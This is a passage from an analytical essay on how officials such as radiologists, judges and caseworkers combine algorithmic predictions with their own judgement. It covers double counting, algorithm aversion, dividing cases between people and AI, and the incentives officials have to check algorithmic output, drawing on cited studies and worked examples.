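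Suppose a condition affects 20% of patients. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and estimates a 25% chance that this patient has it. The AI gives 50%, entirely because of the same shadow, so the correct estimate is still 25%. A radiologist who treats the AI's figure as independent evidence and gives it full weight would apply a likelihood ratio of 4 and arrive at 57%. With the weights the researchers estimated, the estimate would be 35%. The radiologists typically treated a missed condition as twice as bad as a false alarm, which implies a decision threshold of 33%. The AI's figure would therefore raise the estimate above the threshold and lead to an unnecessary follow-up.

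In this example, giving the AI too little weight limits the damage from double counting. In the researchers' model, underuse alone wastes information but does no harm, because the estimate moves in the right direction and stops too soon. Double counting can move the estimate in the wrong direction. The researchers estimate that this happened in 22.5% of assessments, where the AI raised the average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error fell by 0.095 in the 25.1% of assessments where their model predicted a benefit, and rose by 0.032 in the remaining 52.4%, where it made no clear prediction. Overall, the gains and losses nearly cancel. Training that only persuades officials to trust an algorithm more could therefore make some of their decisions worse.

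Officials need a list of the algorithm's inputs to avoid double counting, but this experiment shows that the list isn't enough. The radiologists knew that the AI used only the image in front of them, and they still counted the image twice.

### Dividing cases instead of sharing them

If people use predictions this badly, it may be better to assign each case to either the person or the AI. The researchers calculated the best assignment for one condition, airspace opacity, assuming that each case a radiologist reads costs $10. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to 51%, and in most of these they should not see the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, they should always see the prediction in the cases they decide.

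Two of the researchers then tested such assignments directly. In Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, members of the public judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model at the time of the experiment in 2024, and the researchers adjusted its probabilities so that they were calibrated. In a first round with 1,501 participants, people who saw the AI's probability beat the AI when that probability was between 33% and 69%. Outside this range they would have done better to follow the AI. A second round compared several arrangements:

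| Who decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| People, with one of three rounded probabilities | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

Unlike the radiologists, these participants improved when they saw the AI's predictions, but they still did worse than the AI alone. The best result came mainly from having people and the AI handle different cases. Once the AI had decided the cases where it was confident, showing people its probability for the rest added only 0.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

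The participants also searched less when the AI was confident. In the first round, they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave a probability of 100% than when it gave 50%. This may be sensible rather than automation bias, since there is less to gain from checking a near-certain answer. Across all statements, seeing the AI's probability barely changed the quality of the evidence people gathered themselves. However, for statements the AI rated very likely false, that evidence became 2.7 percentage points less likely to point to the right answer (standard error 1.3). The radiologists showed no sign of stopping early, and took about 4% longer with the AI's predictions. But neither group had a backlog of real cases, so officials under pressure may cut their searches shorter.

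Like the radiologists, the fact-checkers gave the AI too little weight relative to their own evidence, but they did so because they were overconfident. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the fact-checkers' underuse of the AI would have added only 0.1. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves, though two experiments with different tasks can't establish this. An agency should find out which problem its own officials have, because overconfident officials need feedback on their own record more than evidence about the algorithm's record.

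People have less to add when the AI is more accurate. The researchers repeated their calculations with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, assuming that people would respond to any given probability as before. With web access, the model alone would be right 86.4% of the time. If people saw its probability and made every decision, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best division of cases would reach 86.7%, with people deciding about 14% of them. With GPT-4o, giving people every decision was predicted to raise accuracy slightly on the same statements, from 73.3% to 74.1%. The calculation applies to a task where people have little private evidence, so its warning applies to officials who review the same file as the algorithm, not to those who make their own inquiries.

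In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments with 370 measured effects. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination tended to do better than either when people alone outperformed the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI alone was better. Combinations also did worse than the better party alone in tasks that involved making decisions, and did better in tasks that involved creating content than in decision tasks.

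People who are better at a task may also be better at noticing when the algorithm is wrong. As the algorithm improves, an agency will find it harder to justify a human reviewer on grounds of accuracy, unless the reviewer has evidence that the algorithm lacks and uses it well.

### Officials who ignore the advice

Many officials show algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement over an algorithm's. This is the opposite of automation bias, which is often the main worry about human review. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) distinguishes cases where the algorithm is known to perform better, where people are better, and where nobody knows which is better. Aversion is generally a mistake only when the algorithm performs better, and even then there may be a good reason to prefer a person in a particular case.

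People may reject an algorithm's advice because they believe experts have knowledge no algorithm could use, or because they forgive people's errors more readily than an algorithm's. Suppose a caseworker stops using a tool with a 10% error rate after one bad miss, and goes back to unaided judgement with a 20% error rate. The caseworker has reacted to the miss without comparing the two error rates. Some people also want to keep control of a decision, or have moral objections to letting a machine judge a person, and better evidence about the algorithm's accuracy may not change their minds.

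Judges often override algorithms' recommendations, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign in the available studies that judges rely on algorithms too much. Advice can also have little effect on laypeople. In one experiment described in their review, participants who predicted reoffending changed their answers in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, advice made people more accurate, but they still did significantly worse than the algorithm.

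However, frequent overrides don't prove that officials are averse to algorithms. Stevenson and Doleac studied a sentencing tool in Virginia and found that defendants' age, marital status and employment predicted when judges would be more lenient than it advised. Black defendants received longer sentences than the advice implied. A judge who gives a young defendant a lighter sentence may trust the tool's prediction completely but have another reason for leniency. The longer sentences for Black defendants may reflect racial bias.

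Officials can show automation bias even if they often override recommendations. A judge who rejects 30% of recommendations may still accept the other 70% without looking for contrary evidence. To detect this, researchers need cases where the recommendation is known to be wrong, such as those created by the software fault in Allegheny County. Call workers there resisted many of the wrong scores, although the scores still influenced them. Green concluded in 2022 that most research shows people can't reliably perform the oversight that policies ask of them. Later evidence largely supports this, but suggests that underuse and double counting are often the reason, not just blind acceptance.

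### What happens with practice

Most experiments last hours or weeks, but officials use the same tool for years. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged at first, and 12% by the second year.

The radiologists may have learned that the AI was reliable, or they may have become less careful. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but it is a coarse measure of whether individual diagnoses were right. Follow-up scans are also hard to interpret. After a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

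Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes experiments in which people relied more and more on tools that gave them direct answers. When a tool later gave wrong guidance, they were less able to spot even obvious errors, which suggests they had become less careful. The article is an opinion piece and gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

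Lost vigilance is different from lost skill. An examiner who has stopped checking payslips could start again tomorrow, but one who joined after the agency adopted the software may never have learned how to read them. The agency could monitor its staff's skill by having them decide some cases without the software each year and comparing the results over time.

Officials can come to rely less on recommendations. In Virginia, the recommendations' effect on sentences shrank over time, so an agency can't assume that a pattern it finds in the first months will last.

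### Remedies

An agency can require officials to record their own view before they see the algorithm's. This keeps the score from anchoring their first judgement and leaves a record of what they would have decided alone. But it doesn't stop double counting, because a radiologist who has written down 25% can still treat the AI's 50% as new evidence. The radiology experiment provides indirect evidence of this, since its estimates of double counting come only from radiologists who also diagnosed the same patients without the AI, including the 35 who always did so first. The experiment didn't test early recording as a remedy, so it can't show whether double counting would have been worse without early recording.

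An official's recorded view is more useful if a formula combines it with the algorithm's prediction. In the radiology experiment, a statistical combination of the two had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. In the fact-checking experiment, a formula combining people's estimates with the AI's was right 75.3% of the time, hardly better than the 74.9% from dividing the cases between people and the AI. Officials who know that a formula will use their estimates may exaggerate them to get the result they want.

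Showing officials the reasons for a recommendation has a weaker record than its popularity suggests. A Stanford analysis that Spatola summarises found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, chiefly when checking the explanation takes less effort than doing the task and users have some incentive to look for errors. A page of factors and weights may meet neither condition for an examiner with a full caseload. A short note such as "this score already includes the 2019 conviction" is easier to use and is meant to prevent double counting. It might still fail, since the radiologists had comparable information about the AI and did not use it correctly.

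Showing uncertainty doesn't solve the problem either. The radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and did worse when those probabilities were uncertain. In the fact-checking experiment, exact probabilities worked no better than three rounded ones. But neither experiment compared showing a probability with showing only a recommendation, and officials who see no score can't tell how strong their private evidence must be to justify an override.

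Another approach is to change the algorithm. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, Moehring suggests training AI systems on information that people are not already using, so that the system and the person provide independent information. Such a system might predict less well alone but be more useful to the person it advises. The Colorado child-protection tool came close to this by accident because it left the current allegation to the social workers, although they could also look up most of the tool's inputs.

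### Software that recommends nothing

A tool can shape an official's reasoning without producing a score or a recommendation. The US Social Security Administration requires the examiners who first decide disability claims to use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). Its screens and required fields lead examiners through the five steps that regulations set out for deciding whether someone is disabled. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, explains that the software determines the order in which examiners consider evidence, the options they see at each stage and how they explain their reasoning. It then generates the official explanation of the decision from their answers.

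In one version, the agency changed eCAT so that examiners could no longer inadvertently use Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00 to decide a claim. Talbert argues that this changed how the legal standard worked in practice without changing the regulation. But the change may have prevented mistakes, as the word "inadvertently" suggests. The example shows that software can stop examiners from using a line of reasoning, but Talbert gives no figures on how the change affected decisions, so it doesn't show how many claimants were helped or harmed.

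The evidence of an effect on outcomes is better for a tool that does make recommendations. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement changed its risk assessment so that it could no longer recommend releasing people from detention. According to Talbert, one study estimated that this change cut releases by half.

Fixed screens can also improve an official's judgement. A required field for the treating doctor's opinion makes the examiner look for it, so they are less likely to stop searching too early. But required fields can narrow the search if the examiner assumes they cover everything that matters. For instance, a claimant may be able to work on most days but unable to predict which ones. If no screen has a field for this, the examiner has to think of it unprompted and find somewhere to record it.

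To detect this kind of influence, an agency would have to compare decisions before and after a change to eCAT's screens, or give different versions to different examiners at random. Counting overrides won't work, because eCAT gives examiners no recommendation to override. The written explanations won't reveal the influence either, because an argument that has no place in the software may be missing from them. A judge who reviews the claim then can't tell whether the examiner rejected the argument or never considered it.

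## Goals the algorithm was not built to serve

An official who fully accepts an algorithm's prediction can still be right to depart from its recommendation, because the law often lets officials consider more than the outcome the algorithm predicts. A sentencing judge, for example, may consider how much punishment a crime deserves as well as the risk of reoffending. Such departures can make officials look less accurate when an agency compares their decisions with what happened later.

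### How a less accurate decision can be the better one

Suppose a judge chooses only between prison and probation, and considers a new offence by someone on probation exactly as bad as a needless prison term. On risk alone, the judge should imprison anyone with a risk above 50%. Now suppose the law also allows leniency for immaturity, and the judge thinks that imprisoning a 19-year-old has an extra cost $m$, whether or not that person would have reoffended. Prison is then the better choice only if $p\,c_{FN}$ exceeds $(1-p)\,c_{FP} + m$, or

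$$p > \frac{c_{FP}+m}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}.$$

If each error carries a loss of 1 and $m$ is 0.3, the threshold for prison rises from 50% to 65%. Suppose 100 nineteen-year-olds each have a 60% risk of reoffending. Imprisoning them all gives a loss of 40 for the needless terms and 30 for their immaturity (0.3 each), a total of 70. Probation gives a loss of 60 for the new offences, so it is better, even though it results in 60 prediction errors rather than 40.

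Leniency causes the 20 extra errors. No record of outcomes can show whether the judge's goal justifies them, because that depends on $m$, which is a judgement about blame. But the goal doesn't justify every departure from the algorithm, and at a risk of 70% this judge should still choose prison.

### Four explanations for the same departure

The algorithm may leave out a lawful goal. Judges can weigh deterrence and retribution as well as risk, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, and many would add mercy. Which goals are lawful depends on the decision. Showing mercy to a young defendant may be proper at sentencing, but not at a bail hearing in the mid-Atlantic city described earlier, where the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

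Sometimes an algorithm is built for the right goal but relies on a poor proxy, something easy to record that stands in for what the agency cares about, as rearrest stands in for crime. Suppose 20% of released people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, and the police arrest half of the offenders in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other. An algorithm that predicts rearrest perfectly will give the two groups risks of 10% and 5%. A judge who treats the groups alike will predict crime more accurately than the algorithm does, even though her predictions of rearrest are worse.

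Past spending is a similarly poor proxy for medical need. Suppose a health insurer offers home visits from a nurse to the members with the highest predicted spending. Two members have equally severe diabetes, but one lives two hours from a clinic and rarely goes, so the algorithm predicts low spending for that member and recommends no visits. A claims examiner who approves the visits anyway serves the programme's purpose better than one who follows the recommendation.

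An official may also accept the goals and the prediction but weigh false positives and false negatives differently. If a county's threshold for detention is a 40% risk and a judge's is 60%, they will disagree about everyone in between, and no fact about those people can settle the disagreement. Recommendations can also change while predictions stay the same, as happened in the Kentucky bail decisions that Albright studied.

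Finally, the official may present a personal or unlawful preference as one of these reasons. A caseworker who dislikes long drives might write that a remote family would gain little from a visit. A judge who is harsher towards Black defendants might cite the seriousness of their crimes.

### Telling the explanations apart

An agency can begin by asking officials to record a reason for each departure and checking whether the law allows that reason for that kind of decision. This removes some cases, but an official with a bad reason can easily write down a good one. The agency then has to look at many departures together, comparing people with the same score and the same recommendation. Each explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern, shown here for departures towards leniency:

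| Explanation | Pattern to expect in the records |
|---|---|
| Private evidence about risk | The people who receive leniency reoffend less often than their scores predict |
| Lawful goal left out | They reoffend about as often as predicted, and leniency follows the facts that matter to the goal |
| Poor proxy | The proxy outcome matches the score, but a better measure of the real goal does not |
| Different trade-off between errors | Departures go mostly one way and cluster near the threshold |
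| Personal or unlawful preference | Departures follow facts that have nothing to do with the stated goal, such as race or the official's workload |

The most useful check on an official's stated goal is whether the official applies it to everyone it covers. Judges who say they are lenient to women in order to protect children should be just as lenient to fathers who raise children alone, and no more lenient to childless women than to childless men. If they favour women with and without children alike, the stated goal doesn't explain their decisions.

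These patterns are clues and can mislead. Officials often have several motives, and because of selective labels, the records don't show how people kept in jail would have behaved if released. An individual official may also depart from the algorithm too rarely for any pattern to be clear. Nobody can tell from the records whether an official deliberately accepts a group's higher risk or doesn't know about it, because both kinds of official will release the same people. To tell them apart, the agency would have to ask officials for a risk estimate as well as a decision.

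### Sentencing in Virginia

In 2002, Virginia introduced a risk assessment statewide for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences for whom its voluntary sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. The state wanted to free prison beds for violent offenders serving longer terms by diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders to other punishments. Its sentencing commission therefore chose a cutoff that identified the 25% of offenders least likely to be convicted of another felony within three years. For anyone below the cutoff, the judge's cover sheet had the box "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" ticked. The alternative was probation or, for those facing more than a year in prison, possibly a shorter jail term.

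Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, used the cutoff to test whether the recommendation changed sentences. People just below the cutoff closely resemble people just above it, but only those below get the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

Stevenson and Doleac measured the effect of the whole policy by comparing eligible with ineligible defendants before and after its introduction. Incarceration did not fall overall. Judges had apparently become more lenient with people who received the recommendation but stricter with those who did not. The study also found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

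Judges often departed from the tool's advice. They diverted only 44% of the people it recommended for diversion, and 16% of those it did not. Prosecutors share responsibility for these figures, because most convictions came from guilty pleas, and plea agreements reportedly often fixed the sentence in advance.

Virginia judges did not have to explain many of these departures. They had to justify in writing any sentence outside the guidelines, but the recommendation only widened the range of sentences that complied. A judge could therefore ignore it and impose the ordinary guideline sentence without giving a reason.

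Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older defendants with the same score and guideline sentence. The *Online Appendix* (2023) to the published article compares sentence lengths, also controlling for the judge and a second risk estimate that Stevenson and Doleac built. Sentences were about 23% shorter for defendants under 23, 12% shorter for women, 8% shorter for married people and 7% shorter for unemployed people.

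Sentences were about 13% longer for Black defendants. The second risk estimate used race as a predictor, so different reconviction rates among people with similar records probably don't explain this gap. The gap could still reflect facts missing from the data, such as the terms that different lawyers negotiated. But no lawful goal of sentencing makes race relevant, so a gap this large is a good reason to investigate. A later study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions, described in Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, also found apparent discrimination against Black offenders.

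Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude in the published version that if judges had always followed the tool, fewer people would have gone to jail or prison, but young people would have received longer sentences. The effect on incarceration depends on how following the tool is defined. In the appendix, incarceration falls by about 19 percentage points if everyone below the cutoff avoids jail and prison, and by about 7 points if those facing prison get a year in jail instead. In another simulation, where everyone above the cutoff also gets the average sentence for their score, incarceration rises by 5 points, probably because that average is rarely zero.

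The result for young defendants is more consistent. In the appendix's four simulations, their chance of incarceration rises by 8 to 16 percentage points relative to older defendants, compared with about 4 points under the judges' actual decisions. The judges' discretion therefore spared young defendants roughly half to three-quarters of the simulated increase.

Full compliance would not have reliably narrowed the racial gap. In one simulation, where everyone below the cutoff avoids jail and prison, sentences for Black defendants become about 18% longer relative to those for white defendants. The other three simulations show no clear change. The tool doesn't use race, but white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to score below the cutoff than Black defendants with the same guideline sentence. Earlier incarceration, employment, sex and marital status contributed most to the difference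 in scores. Removing the judges' discretion would have stopped them from treating people with the same score differently, but it would also have given more weight to scores that differed by race.

### Is leniency to young defendants a mistake?

Young people are more likely to reoffend, but many courts consider them less blameworthy. In Virginia's tool, being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while five or more earlier adult incarcerations added nine. Age also accounts for about 60% of one violence score from COMPAS, a widely used commercial tool, according to the Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018). A judge who doesn't know how much age counts may assume that a 20-year-old's "high risk" label reflects a bad record. The same article reports that only 29% of Virginia judges were very familiar with the tool they used.

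Two judges can give the same 20-year-old probation for different reasons. One mistakenly thinks that young people seldom reoffend, and correct figures should change that judge's decisions. The other knows the risk but has a policy of punishing young people less because they deserve less punishment, and has no reason to abandon that policy because of the figures.

A judge might also believe that prison makes young people more likely to commit crimes later. This is a factual claim, and Stevenson and Doleac found no support for it in Virginia. Among defendants near the cutoff, incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing, partly because people in prison have less opportunity to offend. The estimate covers defendants of all ages, so prison could still affect the youngest differently.

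Stevenson and Doleac think the leniency toward young defendants was mostly policy. Every American state has a separate justice system for juveniles, and several have special provisions for offenders up to 21 or 25. Stevenson and Doleac also found that judges' departures were unrelated to a second estimate of risk, which the two researchers made from court records. This suggests that judges were not correcting the tool's predictions, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because the second estimate couldn't reflect anything judges learned only at the hearing. The tool also gave judges a ranking without probabilities, so some may have kept underestimating the risk for young people. The state could test this by telling judges the reconviction rates for 20-year-olds and 40-year-olds and seeing whether they sentence differently.

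If the leniency is a deliberate policy, studies that compare judges with algorithms may overstate how badly judges predict, because they count it as error. This objection is weaker in the mid-Atlantic city, where the law rules out such goals and most judges also did worse than the algorithm within each age group.

Leniency also sacrifices less public safety when the tool predicts poorly. Virginia's tool had an AUC of only 0.58, not far above guessing, so a judge who departed from it to serve another goal gave up little ability to prevent crime.

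### Need and benefit in homelessness services

Caseworkers who place homeless households face two conflicting goals. Policies often direct them to serve the most vulnerable household first, while agencies tend to evaluate them by how many households stay housed, as Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) explain in *Budgeting Discretion*. Suppose one place is available. It would raise household A's chance of being stably housed in a year from 20% to 30%, and household B's from 50% to 80%. A is more vulnerable, but B would gain three times as much.

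An algorithm that predicts who will remain homeless without help may rank applicant A above applicant B for a housing place, and its prediction may be perfectly accurate. But it measures only need and doesn't estimate how much the place would help each applicant. A caseworker who thinks the place would help B more can accept the prediction and still choose B.

Pokharel and colleagues model this choice as part of a theory of how officials use a limited number of overrides. They assume that a household's need does not predict how much it would gain. Under that assumption, the less vulnerable of two households gains more half the time, and the neediest of ten gains the most only one time in ten. The conflict between need and gain would be rarer if the neediest households also tended to gain the most, and more common if their problems were the hardest to solve.

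The researchers then examined placements in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers chose between emergency shelter and transitional housing, which offers more support but is scarce. The caseworkers had no algorithm to follow, so the researchers trained a simple decision tree to reproduce the usual placements from 34 facts about each household, then looked for cases where the caseworker had chosen differently. In an earlier study of the same system, they had found that caseworkers departed from the usual pattern more often for households with less severe needs.

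This is consistent with caseworkers favouring the households that would gain most, but nobody observed how much each household would have gained, and the researchers suggest that departures in less severe cases may attract less scrutiny. Departures were also associated with vacancies. For each extra household that had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that a caseworker would use shelter for a household that would usually get transitional housing were about 5% lower.

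An agency that requires caseworkers to serve the neediest first but rewards them for stable housing gives them incompatible instructions. It could state which goal comes first, or combine the two, for instance by giving each place to the neediest household whose chance of stable housing would rise by at least ten percentage points. In the example, both households would qualify and A would get the place. A rule based only on benefit would be harder to defend, because it could pass over the same people every time a place became free.

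### When the official's goals differ from the agency's

An official who weighs errors differently from the agency may still have information the agency lacks. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, works out when that information is worth having despite the difference.

The model has a principal, such as a county, and an agent, such as a caseworker. Both want to know whether something is true, for instance whether a child is being maltreated. The algorithm gives them a probability that it is. The county then either acts on that probability or delegates the decision to the caseworker. If it delegates, the caseworker sees a piece of private evidence that is either worrying or reassuring. The caseworker then updates the probability by Bayes' rule and decides.

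The county prefers to investigate above a probability of $\bar\mu_P$, and the caseworker above $\bar\mu_A$. Between these thresholds they disagree. Let $\mu_0$ be the probability after reassuring evidence and $\mu_1$ the probability after worrying evidence. Xu proves that delegating is strictly better for the county if and only if

$$\mu_0 < \bar\mu_P,\ \bar\mu_A < \mu_1.$$

The evidence must be able to change the decision, and the county must agree with the caseworker's choice whatever the evidence shows. The gap between $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ therefore has to be wider than the gap between the two thresholds. If the evidence can't change the caseworker's decision, delegating has no benefit. If reassuring evidence leaves the probability between the thresholds, the caseworker may close a case that the county would have investigated.

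Suppose the county considers a missed case to cost 7 and a needless investigation to cost 3, so its threshold is 30%. The caseworker finds investigations burdensome and has a threshold of 50%. The algorithm gives each of 100 children a 60% probability of maltreatment. If the county investigates them all, 40 investigations are needless, at a cost of 120. If it delegates, the caseworker first telephones the child's school:

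| How often the call is worrying | Probability after a reassuring call | What the caseworker does | Cost to the county |
|---|---|---|---|
| No call | 60% (score alone) | Investigates all 100 | 120 |
| 60% of maltreated children, 20% of others | 43% | Investigates 44, closes 56 | 192 |
| 80% of maltreated children, 20% of others | 27% | Investigates 56, closes 44 | 108 |

With the weaker evidence, the caseworker misses 24 maltreated children and makes 8 needless investigations. A county that must leave the decision to the caseworker does worse than one with no caseworker. It also does worse than it would with a caseworker who makes no call, because that caseworker would investigate everyone. With the stronger evidence, the probability of maltreatment after a reassuring call falls below both thresholds, so the county agrees with every decision and does better.

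Better information can therefore make it more harmful to require an official to decide. Xu shows that this problem disappears if the county can choose when to delegate, because it can always act on the score instead. Whenever the two thresholds differ and the private evidence is never conclusive, there is some score at which requiring the official to decide makes results worse. Whether human review does harm overall depends on how many cases have such scores.

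In some situations the county could also do better by giving the caseworker a less informative prediction, or none. Xu acknowledges that officials who notice this may stop trusting the algorithm. An agency would probably be better off telling officials its threshold and asking them to apply it. In the example, a caseworker who adopted the county's 30% threshold would never do worse than the county acting alone.

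The exact condition for delegating depends on the evidence having only two possible values. If it had more, the county might disagree with the caseworker after some telephone calls and still benefit from delegating overall. Xu also assumes that the county knows the caseworker's threshold and how informative the evidence is. Real agencies seldom know either, and Xu notes that an official's bias is hard to distinguish from private information.

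The analysis also assumes that the county is right about the costs. Suppose instead that the law treats a missed case and a needless investigation as equally bad, at a cost of 5 each. Investigating all 100 children then costs 200, while the caseworker with the weaker evidence makes 32 errors, which cost 160. The decisions that harmed the county's goals now improve on the score. Whether the caseworker's discretion helps therefore depends on who has the authority to set the costs.

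### Who should set the trade-off

One answer is that goals should be set in the algorithm or the rule, where everyone can see them, and not by individual officials. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, distinguish the policy-makers who choose an algorithm from the officials who decide each case. Their main example is an employment service that uses an algorithm to recommend who should receive training. If officials can depart from the algorithm without limit, the policy-makers have no control over which values the service promotes. Even when officials may change only a small share of decisions, policy-makers who ignore those changes can choose the wrong algorithm.

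Leaving goals to officials also means that similar people get different treatment. Garrett and Monahan found in *Judging Risk* that judges in Virginia varied greatly in how they used the risk assessment and were divided about whether they should use it. One 20-year-old defendant may benefit from appearing before a judge who believes in second chances, while another with the same record appears before a judge who doesn't. A written rule would treat them alike, and voters or courts could challenge it.

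Virginia could write its leniency into the recommendation by giving defendants under 23 a more generous cutoff. The score should stay as accurate as possible, because if the state removed age from it, judges would no longer know the risk they were accepting. Changing the inputs may also achieve little. Virginia later dropped socioeconomic facts such as employment from its tool, and Stevenson and Doleac found no change in incarceration, sentence length, racial disparities or reoffending.

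Tschiatschek and colleagues point out that even an official who could predict perfectly would need to know what the service wants to achieve before deciding whom to send on a training course. If the aim is to raise overall employment, the official should choose the people whose prospects the course would improve most, but the best choice may be different if the service also wants to encourage a particular group to gain qualifications.

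The main argument against writing everything down is that nobody can list every goal in advance. Pokharel and colleagues cite a long tradition of research on front-line officials, according to which no central rule can fully encode their local judgement. A legislature might not foresee, for example, a defendant who is the only carer for a dying parent.

This argument is weaker than it seems, because a legislature can state a goal without foreseeing the facts. For example, it can tell judges to consider hardship to dependants and leave them to find out who the dependants are. Current language models can also apply a goal stated in ordinary language. Someone still has to decide how much hardship outweighs how much risk, but that is a reason to make the decision openly.

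Mercy is the hardest goal to put into a rule. A judge may recognise a case that calls for it without being able to describe such cases in advance, and a rule that granted leniency to everyone who met a description would turn mercy into an entitlement. The law could let officials act on unlisted reasons only in the defendant's favour, so that they couldn't use vague goals to justify harsher treatment. The agency would still have to check who benefits, since the racial gap in Virginia may have arisen partly because judges were more lenient to white defendants.

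It makes sense to build common goals into the rule and leave rare ones to officials, who should give a written reason whenever they depart from a recommendation in either direction. Questions about youth, need versus benefit, and the relative seriousness of different errors arise in thousands of cases, so there is little reason to settle them separately in each one. When officials keep giving the same reason and the rule doesn't cover it, the legislature or agency can decide whether to adopt it as policy. An organization that gains from one kind of error, as a health insurer may gain from wrongful refusals, should not decide alone how to balance the errors.

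## Whether officials have reason to check the algorithm

Officials may approve whatever the algorithm recommends even when they have evidence it lacks, the skill to use that evidence and a lawful goal it leaves out. Checking takes the official's time, but most of the benefit goes to someone else. A benefits examiner who spends half an hour finding that a payslip belongs to another person saves a family from a wrongful refusal, but finishes one fewer claim that day. The agency may also have little reason to want the check if wrongful refusals have no consequences for it.

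### A worker who decides how hard to check

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a case by hand or delegate it to an AI system. The worker chooses how often to delegate and how much effort $s$, between 0 and 1, to spend checking the output. If the AI has made an error, checking detects it with probability

$$\phi(s) = 1-\frac{1}{1+2\alpha s},$$

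where $\alpha$ is the worker's verification ability. More effort catches more errors, but each extra bit of effort adds less than the one before. A worker who detects an error redoes the case by hand. If the AI is right with probability $p_a$ and the worker with probability $p_w$, a delegated case therefore ends correctly with probability

$$p_a + (1-p_a)\,\phi(s)\,p_w.$$

The worker and the institution both want correct decisions, but not equally. In the paper's default example, a correct decision is worth 8 to the worker and an error costs 6. For the institution the figures are 14 and 12, and it counts only 30% of the worker's effort as a cost to itself. The worker alone is right in 75% of cases and the AI in 65%. Checking with full effort costs the worker 1, while doing a case by hand costs between 0 and 5, depending on the worker's speed. With a cost of 2.5, the payoffs per case are:

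| What the worker does | Correct decisions | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides by hand | 75% | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| Accepts the AI's output unchecked | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Checks it, with an ability of 0.5 | 76% | 3.6 | 7.3 |

Delegating to the AI and checking its output is best for both the worker and the institution if the worker is good at checking. But a worker with a checking ability of 0.1 does better by accepting everything unchecked, which leaves the institution worse off than it was without the AI.

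The worker's decision to check depends on whether the first bit of effort pays for itself. A caught error gives the worker a 75% chance of turning a loss of 6 into a gain of 8, at a cost of 2.5 for redoing the case, so it is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8. Checking therefore pays when

$$(1-p_a)\times 8\times 2\alpha > 1.$$

With an AI that is 65% accurate, officials have reason to check only if their ability is above about 0.18. With one that is 95% accurate, their ability must be above 1.25, and the scale in the example ends at 1, so nobody checks. Even an official with an ability of 1 stops checking when the AI's accuracy reaches about 94%.

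The workers in the model stop checking because errors have become too rare to be worth looking for. This isn't automation bias, since they know exactly how accurate the AI is.

Giving up on checking isn't necessarily bad for the public, since unchecked decisions that are 95% accurate are much better than checked ones that are 76% accurate. The institution would still gain from more checking. By its payoffs, anyone with an ability above 0.16 should check the 95% accurate AI. Much of this gap arises because the institution ignores most of the worker's effort, but even if it counted all that effort, anyone with an ability above 0.59 should check.

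A more accurate AI can also make decisions less accurate. Suppose a fast worker needs only 1.25 to do a case by hand but is poor at checking. With a 65% accurate AI, this worker prefers to decide by hand and is right 75% of the time. If the AI improves to 70%, the worker prefers to accept its output unchecked, and accuracy falls to 70%.

Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate the model, not to describe a real workplace. They also show how to estimate the model's quantities from real records, using a radiologist who diagnosed the same 38 patients with and without an AI's help. A diagnosis counted as correct only if it matched the experts' on all 14 conditions. By that standard, the radiologist alone was right for 17 patients and the AI alone for 14. With the AI's help, the radiologist was right for 15 and took about a third less time. A difference of two patients proves little,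 but the model predicts this kind of trade, in which a person saves time and loses some accuracy.

The model is too favourable to checking because its workers never mistake a correct output for an error. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, by contrast, mostly made decisions worse when they departed from the algorithm. An agency should therefore find out whether its officials can recognise errors before it pays them to look for more.

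### Blame for departing from advice

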